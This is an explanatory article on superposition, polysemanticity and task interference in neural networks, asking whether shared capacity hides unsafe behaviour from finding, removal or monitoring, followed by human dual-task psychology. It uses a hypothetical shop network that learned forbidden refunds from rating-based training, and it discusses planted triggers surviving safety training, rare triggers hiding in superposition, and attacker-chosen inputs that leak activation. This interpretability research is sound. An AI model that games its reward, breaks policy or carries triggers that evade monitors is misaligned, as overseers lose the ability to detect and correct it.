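# How Tasks Share Capacity Inside One Neural Network, and Whether Sharing Hides Unsafe Behaviour

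## What it means for tasks to share a network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers adjusted during training, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Developers rarely train a network for a single task. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, uses one set of numbers to translate, summarise, write code and do thousands of other things. It may also learn unwanted behaviours, such as flattering the user or writing insecure code under certain conditions. The practical question is whether sharing a network with so many useful tasks makes an unwanted behaviour harder to find, remove or monitor.

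How a network divides its parts among its tasks affects whether one behaviour can be removed without harming others. If the behaviour has its own parts, someone who locates them can cut them out and leave everything else alone, but if it shares parts with translation or arithmetic, cutting them out may damage those abilities too.

In this field, a task is a mapping from inputs to wanted outputs. *Universal limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures* (Petri, Musslick and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of naming the colour of whatever appears on a screen, which maps colours to spoken words. "Wanted" means only that training rewards the output, so a bad habit counts as a task if the training data rewarded it, even by accident.

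### Units, directions, features and circuits

A network consists of layers of simple units, or neurons. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and usually passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The result is the unit's activation. Training sets the weights, while the activations change with every input.

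The activations of one layer form a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. Two units give a plane, while a language model's layers have thousands of dimensions. A direction in this space is a weighted mix of units, such as "0.8 of unit 1 and 0.6 of unit 2".

Directions matter because networks seem to use them to represent features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a text being in French. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed that features correspond to directions, with a single neuron as the simplest case. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, requires that a feature both match a direction and have a causal effect, so that turning it up or down changes what the model does. It treats the idea that features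 are directions as an approximation that works in some settings and fails in others, and the same caution applies wherever "direction" appears below.

Many neurons in a neural network are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties. Olah and colleagues describe one in an image-recognition network that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, with no subtle property common to all three. Polysemantic neurons make a network hard to read, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each could stand for any of 25 relations. As Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) note in *Toy Models of Superposition*, it would be convenient if every neuron stood for one property, such as the colour red.

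Weights link features in one layer to features in the next. A car detector, for example, can draw on a wheel detector and a window detector. The subset of parts that causes a given behaviour is called a circuit. To test whether a part belongs to a circuit, researchers use ablation. They switch the part off, often by setting its activation to zero, and check which behaviours get worse.

### Three arrangements in one small network

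Suppose an online shop trains a tiny network to handle customer letters. The network has two units between input and output, and it has learned two tasks. The urgency task marks letters that need a fast reply. The refund task approves refunds that the shop's policy forbids. The network learned the refund task without anyone at the shop asking for it, because the shop trained it on customer ratings and angry customers gave high ratings to replies that granted them refunds.

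The tasks might be *shared*, meaning that they use the same computation. In that case, unit 1 measures whether the customer is upset, both outputs depend on that measurement, and unit 2 does nothing. Switching off unit 1 stops both tasks.

The two tasks might be *isolated*, with a separate unit for each. Unit 1 responds to mentions of a deadline and feeds only the urgency output, while unit 2 responds to anger and feeds only the refund output. Turning off unit 1 breaks urgency marking but doesn't stop the bad refunds, and turning off unit 2 stops the bad refunds without changing anything else.

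Tasks might also be *superposed*, meaning that different computations use overlapping directions in the same units. Suppose a deadline raises unit 1 by 0.8 and unit 2 by 0.6, while anger raises unit 1 by 0.8 and lowers unit 2 by 0.6. The urgency output detects deadlines by weighting the two units by 0.8 and 0.6, and the refund output detects anger by weighting them by 0.8 and −0.6. For a calm letter with a deadline, the urgency output receives its full signal, 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1. The refund output also receives 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.28, even though the writer is not angry. Switching off unit 1 cuts both tasks to 0.36 of their normal signal, so we can't assign the unit to either task from that result.

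A network with two tasks and two units can avoid this leak. If a network has far more features than units, the leak is unavoidable because there are not enough perpendicular directions for every feature to have its own. Elhage and colleagues call it superposition when a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a picture of two units much like these. Rotating both directions of the isolated arrangement together can make a deadline give 0.8 and 0.6 while anger gives 0.6 and −0.8. Each unit is then polysemantic because it responds to both properties, but the directions are still perpendicular, and the leak is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. Finding that switching off one unit hurts two tasks doesn't prove much either, since that happens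 in the shared, rotated and superposed networks alike.

Erasing a direction is more informative than switching off a unit. Erasing the refund direction means subtracting the part of the activations that lies along it and leaving the rest unchanged. The table shows the strength of each task's signal after each kind of damage, where 1 is normal.

| Arrangement | Urgency, unit 1 off | Refund, unit 1 off | Urgency, refund direction erased |
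|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Isolated | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotated | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Superposed | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.92 |

The last column shows how much of the urgency signal is lost if the shop erases the refund direction to get rid of the bad refunds. The loss is 8 per cent in the superposed network and 100 per cent in the shared one. This calculation assumes that the directions are known. In a real language model nobody knows them at the outset, so researchers have to estimate them from activations or weights.

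### Transfer and interference

When two tasks use the same parts of a network, learning one can improve the other, which is called transfer. Learning or running one can also harm the other, which is called interference.

*Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) defines transfer and interference during learning in a way that can be computed. The loss measures how wrong the network's output is on an example. The gradient lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly, and a training step moves the weights a small amount in the direction opposite to the gradient. Let *g*ᵢ and *g*ⱼ be the gradients on examples *i* and *j*. Their dot product, *g*ᵢ · *g*ⱼ, is found by multiplying the two lists weight by weight and adding the products. A small step of size η on example *i*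 changes the loss on example *j* by about −η (*g*ᵢ · *g*ⱼ). Training on *i* therefore lowers the loss on *j* when the dot product is positive, which is transfer, and raises it when the dot product is negative, which is interference.

When two examples depend on entirely separate weights, every product is zero, and so is their sum. Fully isolated tasks can therefore neither help nor harm each other in learning. The measure describes only one moment of training, so the same two examples may help each other early on and interfere later.

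Over time, the same two tasks can both help and interfere with each other. *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* (Holton, Braun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a French speaker, who will learn Italian faster than a Korean speaker but may then start putting Italian words into French sentences. When new learning overwrites old learning in a network, researchers call it catastrophic interference.

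Transfer between tasks can be bad for safety, because it can also improve unwanted behaviour. In the shared version of the shop's network, marking urgent letters and issuing forbidden refunds both rely on the same measure of how upset a customer is. Every letter that improves this measure for marking urgency also makes the trigger for forbidden refunds more precise.

Interference from *running* a task involves no change of weights, as when 0.28 leaks from a deadline into the refund output. Psychologists measure a related effect in people, called dual-task interference. Musslick and Cohen (2021), in *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control*, define it as the drop in performance when someone attempts a task alongside another instead of alone.

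### Two kinds of capacity

"Capacity" has at least two meanings in this literature, and arguments go wrong when one stands in for the other.

Storage capacity is how much a network can hold in its weights and activations across all inputs. Research on superposition is mostly about how many features a layer can store while keeping each one readable. Shi and colleagues list seven different quantities that papers discuss as capacity, from the ratio of features to dimensions to limits on the functions a network can compute.

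Concurrent capacity is how many tasks a network can perform at once without interference. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (Ravi, Musslick and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes multi-task learning, which is training one network on several tasks, from multitasking, which is performing several of them in one pass from input to output. Its example is a simulated drone with two inputs, a GPS position and a camera image, and two outputs, a location in the image and a type of object. The drone's network can learn four tasks, one for each pairing of an input with an output, but it cannot perform all four at once. Naming the object expected at a GPS position and naming the object in the camera image both need the object output, and the two answers may differ.

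Petri and colleagues define a network's concurrent capacity as the size of the largest set of tasks it can perform at once without interference between them. Musslick and Cohen attribute this limit to the network's modules. A module is a group of closely connected units that represents one type of information. It can hold only one pattern of activity at a time, so if two tasks need different patterns in the same module, the network must perform them one at a time.

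Human dual-task studies mostly measure concurrent capacity. A person who cannot do two sums at once has not run out of room to remember arithmetic, so these studies provide little direct evidence about how many features a language model can store. The two capacities are related, however, because each active superposed feature interferes with the signals of the others. When a layer stores many features in superposition, they are harder to read if an input activates many of them at once.

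### Finding, removing and monitoring

"Harder to deal with" covers three different tests of an unwanted behaviour.

- **Finding** means discovering that the model has the behaviour, without knowing beforehand what to look for, and tracing it to the parts that cause it.
- **Removing** means changing the model so that it no longer shows the behaviour on any input, including inputs that nobody has tried, while it keeps its other abilities.
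- **Monitoring** means telling from the model's activations, while it is in use, whether the behaviour is under way on the present input.

A method can pass one of these and fail the others. The usual tool for monitoring is a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from activations. Training a probe requires labelled examples, so someone must already know about the behaviour. A good probe therefore doesn't show that its maker could have found the behaviour unaided, nor does it show how to remove the behaviour. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels and place "a decoder can read this value" well below "changing this value changes the model's behaviour". For example, a probe might read anger perfectly from the shop network's activations even if the refund output didn't depend on anger, in which case erasing the anger direction would leave the refunds unchanged.

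Finding a mechanism does not guarantee that researchers can remove the behaviour either. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers may lack reliable control over a behaviour even after confirming the mechanism's causal role. They cite, among other reasons, the "hydra effect", in which other parts of a network compensate for a part that someone has switched off. Sharing can also prevent removal, because the shop may know exactly which unit drives the refunds but need that unit for other tasks. Monitoring can be difficult too, since an investigator can catch a behaviour in the model's outputs and still have no usable signal inside the model. If a simple linear probe fails, the feature may still be present in a form that only a more complicated decoder can read.

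Removing a behaviour is perhaps the easiest test to pass by mistake. The shop could retrain its network on letters with correct refund decisions and eliminate the bad refunds without learning which units had caused them or whether they would return. Tests of outputs can confirm that a behaviour is present but never that it is absent. If the retraining letters don't contain whatever triggers the behaviour, the gradient on them puts little pressure on the mechanism to change. Barez and colleagues say this probably explains why some planted behaviours, which researchers train into a model on purpose, survive safety training.

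Sharing could make some of the tests harder and others easier. In the shop's shared network, a monitor that reads the "this customer is upset" feature would flag every upset customer, including those with a valid claim to a refund. Removing the feature would also harm the urgency task. But the feature might be easier to find, because researchers are likely to have already catalogued a feature that serves many tasks, and a search through its uses could reveal the refunds. It is hard to tell by reasoning alone which of these effects would be strongest in a large model.

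The evidence comes from several kinds of study. Mathematicians work out the downsides of overlapping directions under stated assumptions, and psychologists measure what happens when people do two things at once. Other researchers train networks on one task after another, analyse the parts of small multitask networks, or compare the circuits that language models use for different tasks. The most direct evidence on safety comes from experiments in which researchers plant a behaviour in a network, so they can score each method against a known answer. However, a deliberately planted behaviour may be represented differently from one that developed as the network learned its other tasks.

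## The mathematics of overlapping features

The leak between the shop's two superposed directions was avoidable and brought no benefit. Overlap becomes useful when features outnumber dimensions. Elhage and colleagues studied this case in a toy model, a network small enough that a researcher can account for every weight.

### Squeezing features through a bottleneck

The input to the toy model is a list of *n* numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. A feature's strength is usually zero, and otherwise it takes a random value between 0 and 1. Researchers use the word "sparse" for features that are rarely active. The network must compress the list into *m* numbers, with *m* smaller than *n*, and then rebuild the original list from them.

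Each feature *i* has a direction φᵢ in the *m*-dimensional space. The hidden activations are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. To read feature *i* back, the network takes the dot product of this sum with φᵢ, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The loss is the squared error on each feature, weighted by an importance that the experimenter sets.

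The smallest case has two equally important features and one dimension. The network can keep one feature and always output the average for the other. Alternatively, it can give the features the directions +1 and −1, so that the hidden number is *x*₁ − *x*₂. If only feature 1 is active, its readout is exact, and the readout for feature 2 is negative, so the ReLU correctly sets it to zero. Errors arise only when both features are active and partly cancel.

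Suppose each feature is active with probability *p*, independently of the other. Dropping a feature causes an error whenever that feature is active, and the average loss is *p*/3 − *p*²/4. Overlap causes an error only when both are active, and the average loss is *p*²/3. At *p* = 0.05 the two losses are 0.0160 and 0.0008, so the loss from dropping a feature is about 19 times the loss from overlap. The losses are equal at *p* = 4/7, and for more frequent features dropping one gives the lower loss.

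Elhage and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the two most important had perpendicular directions and the other three were not represented. When each feature was inactive 80 per cent of the time, four features were represented as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, all five were represented, with their directions forming a pentagon.

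Without the ReLU, negative interference between features does as much harm as positive interference, and representing more features than dimensions never helps. Shi and colleagues quantify the difference for two features in one dimension. As the features become rarer, a readout with a ReLU recovers almost all of their variation, while any linear readout misses at least half.

### Fractions of a dimension

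Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of a feature as the fraction of a dimension it occupies:

*C*ᵢ = (φᵢ · φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ · φⱼ)²

The sum in the denominator runs over all features, including *i* itself. A feature perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1, and any overlap, positive or negative, lowers it. A feature whose vector has zero length counts as having a capacity of 0.

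Three vectors of length 1 can lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. Each has a dot product of 1 with itself and −1/2 with each of the others, so its capacity is 1 / (1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. The three capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions in the plane.

Five evenly spaced vectors are 72 degrees apart. Each has a dot product of about 0.309 with its two neighbours and about −0.809 with the other two. The squares are about 0.095 and 0.655, so each vector's capacity is 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.095 + 2 × 0.655) = 2/5, and the five capacities again add up to 2.

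Scherlis and colleagues prove that the total capacity can never exceed the number of dimensions, but it can be lower. The shop's two superposed directions have a capacity of 0.93 each, or 1.85 in all, so that arrangement leaves some of the plane's capacity unused.

Capacity describes the geometry, but how well the network can read a feature also depends on which other features are active. The table shows this for the triangle, with no bias. The example in its last row comes from *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

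| True strengths | Dot products | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.3, 0, −0.3 | 0.3, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, the interference is entirely negative, so the ReLU removes all of it. With two equally strong features, the readout picks out the right ones but at half strength. If one of the two is much weaker, it disappears. Three equally strong features cancel completely, so the hidden activations are the same as for an empty input.

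These failures are rare if the features are rarely active. When each of the three is independently active 5 per cent of the time, only about one in twenty inputs that activate any feature activates more than one.

Neighbouring features in the pentagon also leak positively into each other's readouts, and the ReLU lets positive numbers through. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks compensate with a slightly negative bias and longer vectors. Cancelling the leak from a feature at full strength would take a bias of −0.45, but any feature weaker than 0.31 would then have a readout of zero.

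In a high-dimensional layer, unlike in a plane, many features can each have a very small overlap with every other, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The main limit is then how many features are active at once. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that can read back every combination of active features needs a width that grows nearly as the square of that number. A more complex decoder, which searches for the sparsest explanation of the activations, needs a width that grows only in proportion to the number of active features, apart from a logarithmic factor.

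### How training divides the capacity

Scherlis and colleagues treat capacity as a fixed total divided among features. A feature's marginal benefit is how much the loss would fall if the feature had slightly more capacity. When capacity is divided optimally, moving some from one feature to another cannot lower the loss, so all features with a fraction of a dimension must have the same marginal benefit, λ.

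A feature gets a whole dimension to itself if its marginal benefit is still above λ at that point. It gets no capacity if its marginal benefit is below λ even at zero capacity. Features between these extremes are superposed.

Sharing also requires diminishing returns, meaning that the first increment of capacity given to a feature lowers the loss more than the last. If returns increase, fully representing one feature always lowers the loss more than half-representing two. Scherlis and colleagues find diminishing returns for sparse features and increasing returns for frequent ones.

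"Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks" calculates exactly how much capacity each feature gets in a network that must compute a weighted sum of squared features, where the weight *v*ᵢ is the importance of feature *i*. The allocation depends on kurtosis, *k*, a statistic that is high when a quantity is usually near zero and occasionally large. A feature is superposed when its importance lies between 2λ/(*k* − 1) and λ. For features that are active 5 per cent of the time, with uniformly distributed strengths when active, *k* is 36. A feature of importance λ then gets a full dimension, one of importance 0.5λ gets 0.47 of a dimension, and features below about 0.06λ get no capacity. When features are active 60 per cent of the time or more, *k* is 3 or less and no features are superposed.

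Every feature in that calculation is equally rare. Elhage and colleagues started from the pentagon, with each feature active 5 per cent of the time, and then made one feature rarer. The other four moved closer to it, leaving it less space. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement changed abruptly to two pairs of opposite directions, with none for the rare feature.

A network can represent more features when all of them are rare, but it favours common features over rarer ones. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives every feature the same importance and still finds a phase in which the network overlaps some features and leaves others out.

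### A rare but dangerous behaviour

These formulas have no term for danger. Importance means a feature's effect on the training loss, so a feature that could cause a disaster counts for little if it hardly changes the average loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, suggests that rare features are natural candidates for superposition and that safety-critical ones may require cleaner directions. Training will produce those directions only if the loss penalises mistakes on safety-critical features heavily enough.

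If a behaviour's trigger appears in one training text in a million, the capacity account predicts that the trigger's feature will either be superposed or not be learned at all. A wider network is more likely to learn the feature, because its extra dimensions lower λ and allow it to represent features that a narrower network would drop.

A behaviour can be strong even with a small share of capacity. Elhage and colleagues found that features which never occur together tend to get opposite directions, while those which occur together tend to get perpendicular ones. The feature for a rare trigger would therefore tend to point opposite a feature from unrelated texts. Each feature in an opposite pair has a capacity of only 1/2, but it can be read out exactly whenever its partner is inactive, so the behaviour could work perfectly on its trigger.

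However, removing one feature could damage others that overlap with it. When two features point in opposite directions, erasing the direction of one erases the other completely. In the triangle, the other two features would each keep three quarters of their signal. In a high-dimensional layer with tiny overlaps, the loss to any one feature could be negligible.

Overlap can also activate a feature that is absent from the input. In the pentagon without a bias, two features at full strength together leak 0.62 into the feature between them. An attacker could look for harmless inputs that add up this way. Elhage and colleagues found that, as superposition formed, their toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to small, deliberately chosen changes in the input.

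These predictions are about individual features, but a behaviour usually depends on several. The forbidden refunds in the shop might depend on anger, which is common in customer letters and useful for other tasks. A dangerous behaviour could combine one rare trigger with many common, well-represented features. We can't tell from the toy model how likely this is, because its features are given in advance and it only has to copy each one to the output.

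The account also gives a reason to be careful with planted behaviours. Researchers who plant a trigger may train on many examples of it, which raises its effect on the loss. The planted behaviour might then get a cleaner direction than one that arose from a handful of texts.

### Computing with superposed features

A real layer also has to compute new features from old ones, such as "the customer is angry *and* has a receipt". *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies a task called Universal-AND. The input has *m* on-or-off features, with at most a fixed number *s* on at once. For every pair of features, the network must compute whether both are on.

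The obvious solution uses one neuron for each pair of features. Each neuron computes ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1), which is 1 if both features are on and 0 otherwise. With a thousand features, this takes 499,500 neurons.

Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, so that it responds when at least two features in its subset are on. To check whether two given features are both on, they average all the neurons whose subsets contain both. Other active features disturb some of these neurons, but few features are on at once, so the disturbance mostly averages out.

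If each input feature has its own unit, the number of neurons needed for a fixed error tolerance ε grows only as a power of log *m*. If the inputs are superposed too, the paper's theorem gives a width of about √*m*/ε², while its abstract gives *m*^(2/3), both ignoring logarithmic factors.

These results describe growth for very large *m* and ignore factors that can be enormous. The proof for separate inputs uses about log⁸ *m*/ε² neurons. For a thousand features, log⁸ *m* is roughly five million, ten times the number of pairs. Unless the unstated constant is small, the proof's construction would need more neurons at that size than the obvious one.

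Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights already contains a readout for every pair. This makes it more plausible that trained networks could compute this way, but it doesn't show that later layers use those readouts.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves an upper limit on the number of features a network can compute. It considers one network design that must be able to perform any task in a large family, depending on how its weights are set. One such family is all the reorderings of *m*′ features. There are *m*′! reorderings, so specifying one takes about *m*′ log *m*′ bits. A network with *n* neurons has on the order of *n*² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, *n*² must be at least on the order of *m*′ log *m*′, so *n* neurons can compute at most on the order of *n*²/log *n* features.

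The limit also covers lists of pairwise ANDs, and it holds even if only two input features are on at once and the network is allowed some errors. Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come within a logarithmic factor of this limit when the number of active input features is fixed. Storing *m*′ features can take as few as log *m*′ neurons, so computing features takes exponentially more neurons than storing them.

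This limit is consistent with Hänni and colleagues' construction, which computes about *m*²/2 features with far fewer than *m* neurons. Universal-AND is a single fixed task, and a network that performs only one task needs no bits to specify which task it is. Their neuron count also leaves out the readout weights.

The limit on how many features a layer can compute does little to rule out hidden behaviours, because it allows about ten million features in a layer of 10,000 neurons, if constant factors are ignored.

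It is less clear whether training finds such solutions. In 2025 researchers disputed whether "compressed computation", in which a trained network appears to compute more functions than it has neurons, is computation in superposition. *Compressed Computation* (2025) trains small networks on Universal-AND and describes the resulting circuits as dense, unlike the sparse random connections in Hänni and colleagues' construction. However, Adler and Shavit report that later work found one of their techniques in toy networks trained in the ordinary way.

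A network can have a low average error without computing in superposition. With 50 neurons, it could compute 50 out of 100 functions correctly, ignore the rest and still have half the error of a network that computes none. It would be computing in superposition only if its error were lower than that, and lower *because* few inputs are active at once.

### Overlap without a shortage

*What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a 2024 workshop paper, shows that features can overlap for reasons other than the lack of room described so far. Neurons can come to serve several unrelated features even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own, which the paper calls incidental polysemanticity.

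Training starts from random weights, so each feature is slightly associated with some neuron from the start. If training also favours sparse activations, the neuron with the strongest initial association tends to become the only one that represents the feature. If two features happen to start with the same neuron, training can strengthen both associations.

Some features are likely to start on the same neuron by chance, just as two people in a large group are likely to share a birthday, because there are many possible pairs. With *n* features and *m* neurons, there are about *n*²/2 pairs, and each pair has a 1/*m* probability of starting on the same neuron. For 256 features and 4,096 neurons, this gives about eight collisions, even though there are sixteen neurons for every feature. According to the summary in *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a constant fraction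 of collisions result in polysemantic neurons.

The argument holds only if the two features rarely occur together. If they often did, sharing a neuron would raise the loss, and training would tend to separate them. A rare trigger and an unrelated everyday feature easily meet this condition.

Features can also overlap because they are related. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives the days of the week as an example. A network may place them in the same plane because their order matters, and separating them into seven independent directions would lose that order.

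Features can overlap by chance or because they are related, so overlap doesn't prove that a network has run out of room. A larger network would relieve a shortage of room, but it would not necessarily separate features that overlap for these reasons.

### Superposition in large language models

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence from a large model, Anthropic's commercial language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The study used sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million directions, with fewer than 300 active on average for each token (a word or piece of a word). About 65 per cent never became active in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves some 12 million in use. Many match recognisable concepts,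 such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and changing their strength changes the model's output.

Language models have thousands of dimensions per layer, so if even 1 per cent of those 12 million directions are separate features of the model, features far outnumber dimensions. This is a strong argument for superposition, but the method presupposes that there are many features. A sparse autoencoder is built to return a large set of sparse directions, and it may split one feature into several. Shi and colleagues also cite an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Understandable directions are therefore weak evidence about how many features the model has.

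Counting the meanings of single neurons can also overstate how much features overlap. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters and found that some of the apparent overlap comes from words with several meanings. A neuron that responds to both river banks and savings banks may just be detecting the word "bank". The amount of superposition may vary between layers. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* reports experiments in which early layers held many features in superposition, while middle layers had some neurons dedicated to single high-level features.

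Barez and colleagues still list superposition among the field's core hypotheses in their 2026 survey. The word "hypothesis" seems right to me for the general claim, which is well supported for storage but much less so for computation.

Even a complete list of features would leave the weights hard to interpret. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) point out that superposition affects the connections between features as well as the features themselves. Some connections serve no useful function and exist only because feature directions overlap. They regard such connections as a central obstacle to moving from explaining single outputs to explaining the whole model.

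## Human dual-task experiments and the network theory behind them

The triangle of features gave a garbled readout when several features were active together. People have a similar limit when they do several tasks at once. Psychologists have studied this limit for more than a century, often with tasks that seem too easy to interfere with each other, and several psychologists now attribute it to sharing between tasks. Their theory also makes predictions about artificial networks.

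### Two simple tasks in quick succession

Suppose a tone sounds and you have to say whether it is high or low. Shortly afterwards a letter appears and you have to press the matching key. If the letter comes a second after the tone, you respond to it about as fast as if there had been no tone. As the gap between the tone and the letter shrinks, you respond to the letter more slowly, often by more than 200 milliseconds, while your response time to the tone usually stays about the same.

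Telford demonstrated this slowing in 1931 and named it the psychological refractory period, after the brief period when a neuron that has just fired is hard to fire again. *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks* (Pashler, 1994) lists experiments that found it with many pairs of responses, including a hand movement with an eye movement and a spoken word with a foot press. The slowing persists when the gap is the same on every trial, so surprise doesn't explain it. It almost disappears when people perceive the first stimulus but don't have to respond to it.

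Pashler's explanation is a bottleneck in choosing responses. Each task consists of perceiving the stimulus, choosing a response and producing it. Perception and production can overlap with the other task, but the mind can choose only one response at a time, so the second choice must wait until the first is made.

For example, suppose perception takes 100 milliseconds, choice 200 and production 100. Either task alone then takes 400 milliseconds. The choice for the tone ends 300 milliseconds after the tone sounds. If the letter appears 50 milliseconds after the tone, you have perceived it 150 milliseconds after the tone but can't start choosing a key until 300.

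| Gap between stimuli (ms) | Wait before choosing (ms) | Response time to the letter (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 600 |
| 50 | 150 | 550 |
| 150 | 50 | 450 |
| 200 | 0 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 400 |

When the gap is under 200 milliseconds, shortening it by one millisecond adds one millisecond to the response time, so a graph of response time against the gap has a slope of −1. Measured slopes are often close to −1.

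Pashler compares the bottleneck to a bank with one teller. If the customer ahead of you is slow at the window, he delays you as well as himself, but he delays only himself if he is slow to count his money afterwards. You can fill in your deposit slip slowly while you wait without finishing any later, but every extra minute you spend at the window makes you a minute later.

Experiments have tested each of these cases. Pashler and Christian sometimes required three key presses instead of one as the first response. This delayed the end of the first task by 489 milliseconds but the second response by only 64, which suggests that most of the extra work took place away from the window. When other researchers made the second stimulus harder to see, this slowed the second response less at short gaps, when people had to wait anyway. McCann and Johnston made the second choice harder by scrambling which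 shape went with which key. This slowed the second response by about 60 milliseconds at every gap.

The same method places memory retrieval inside the bottleneck, because recalling a poorly learned word pair also adds a constant delay. Recognising familiar things doesn't seem to require the bottleneck. People searching a briefly shown display for a green T were almost as accurate while choosing a response to a tone as they were when a long gap separated the two tasks. However, if choosing a response were the only bottleneck, the delay in the key-press experiment should have been zero, but it was 64 milliseconds. Pashler concedes that response choice may not fully explain the interference.

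### Divisible capacity and multiple resources

Other psychologists think that people divide a limited supply of mental capacity between tasks. Kahneman proposed a single supply, which people can split in any proportion. When overlapping tasks share this supply, both should slow down, because neither gets the full amount. The first response often doesn't slow down, which counts against an even split. But people who can divide their capacity might still give all of it to the first task, especially if the experimenter told them to prioritise it.

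A bottleneck can therefore be structural, meaning that people can't choose two responses at once, or strategic, meaning that they could but don't. Both produce the same curve, so we can't tell from the refractory-period experiment alone which kind it is.

Wickens and others proposed that people have several separate resources, and that interference between two tasks depends on which ones they share. Musslick, Saxe and colleagues illustrate this in *On the Rational Boundedness of Cognitive Control* with an experiment Shaffer published in 1975. After a little practice, people managed reasonably well at repeating speech aloud while typing a text they could see. They then had to type the speech while reading the text aloud, which was virtually impossible even after extensive practice, although both pairs of tasks involved the same senses and kinds of response.

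Repeating speech needs only a representation of how words sound, and copying text needs only one of how they are spelled. Taking dictation and reading aloud convert between sound and spelling in opposite directions, so each task needs both representations, and the two tasks use them for different words. A general bottleneck doesn't readily explain the contrast between these two pairs of tasks, though defenders of the bottleneck theory could reply that repeating a word hardly requires a choice.

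The multiple-resource view is weak because it can explain almost anything. As Musslick and Cohen recount, Meyer and Kieras complained in 1997 that theorists could invent a new resource for every result that didn't fit. The view also risks being circular if the only evidence that two tasks share a resource is that they interfere. It needs a measure of what tasks share that doesn't depend on whether they interfere.

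### What practice does

Schumacher, Seymour and colleagues (2001), in *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance*, tried to remove every strategic reason for delay. They tested eight students and excluded one who made too many errors. The students said "one", "two" or "three" when they heard a low, medium or high tone, and pressed the corresponding key when they saw a circle on the left, in the middle or on the right. The tone and the circle came at the same moment, the instructions gave the tasks equal priority, and the students earned bonuses for fast, correct responses. The table gives mean response times in milliseconds.

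| Task | Alone, session 2 | Together, session 2 | Alone, session 5 | Together, session 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | 604 | 725 | 445 | 456 |
| Circle | 306 | 352 | 279 | 283 |

After about 2,000 trials per task, doing both at once slowed responses to the tone by 11 milliseconds, down from 121, and responses to the circle by 4, down from 46. Neither remaining slowdown was statistically significant, but the experiment had too few people to detect a small one reliably.

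The same students then took a standard refractory-period test, in which the circle came after the tone and they had to answer the tone first. The slowing returned, and errors on the circle task rose from 2.6 per cent at the longest gap to 12 per cent at the shortest. Schumacher and colleagues attribute this to caution under the new instructions, and the arithmetic at least partly supports them. With times counted from the tone, a practised student would answer the tone at about 456 milliseconds and a circle that appeared at 50 milliseconds at about 333. Just keeping to the required order would therefore mean delaying the circle response by more than 120 milliseconds.

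The result could still fit a bottleneck, because the circle task was so quick that its choice may have ended before the choice for the tone began. Schumacher and colleagues therefore gave eleven new students a scrambled mapping from positions to keys, which made the circle task about as slow as the tone task. After six sessions, doing both tasks together still slowed responses by an average of 96 milliseconds for the tone and 56 for the circle. Some students slowed very little and others slowed a lot, which the researchers attributed to daring and cautious ways of scheduling the tasks.

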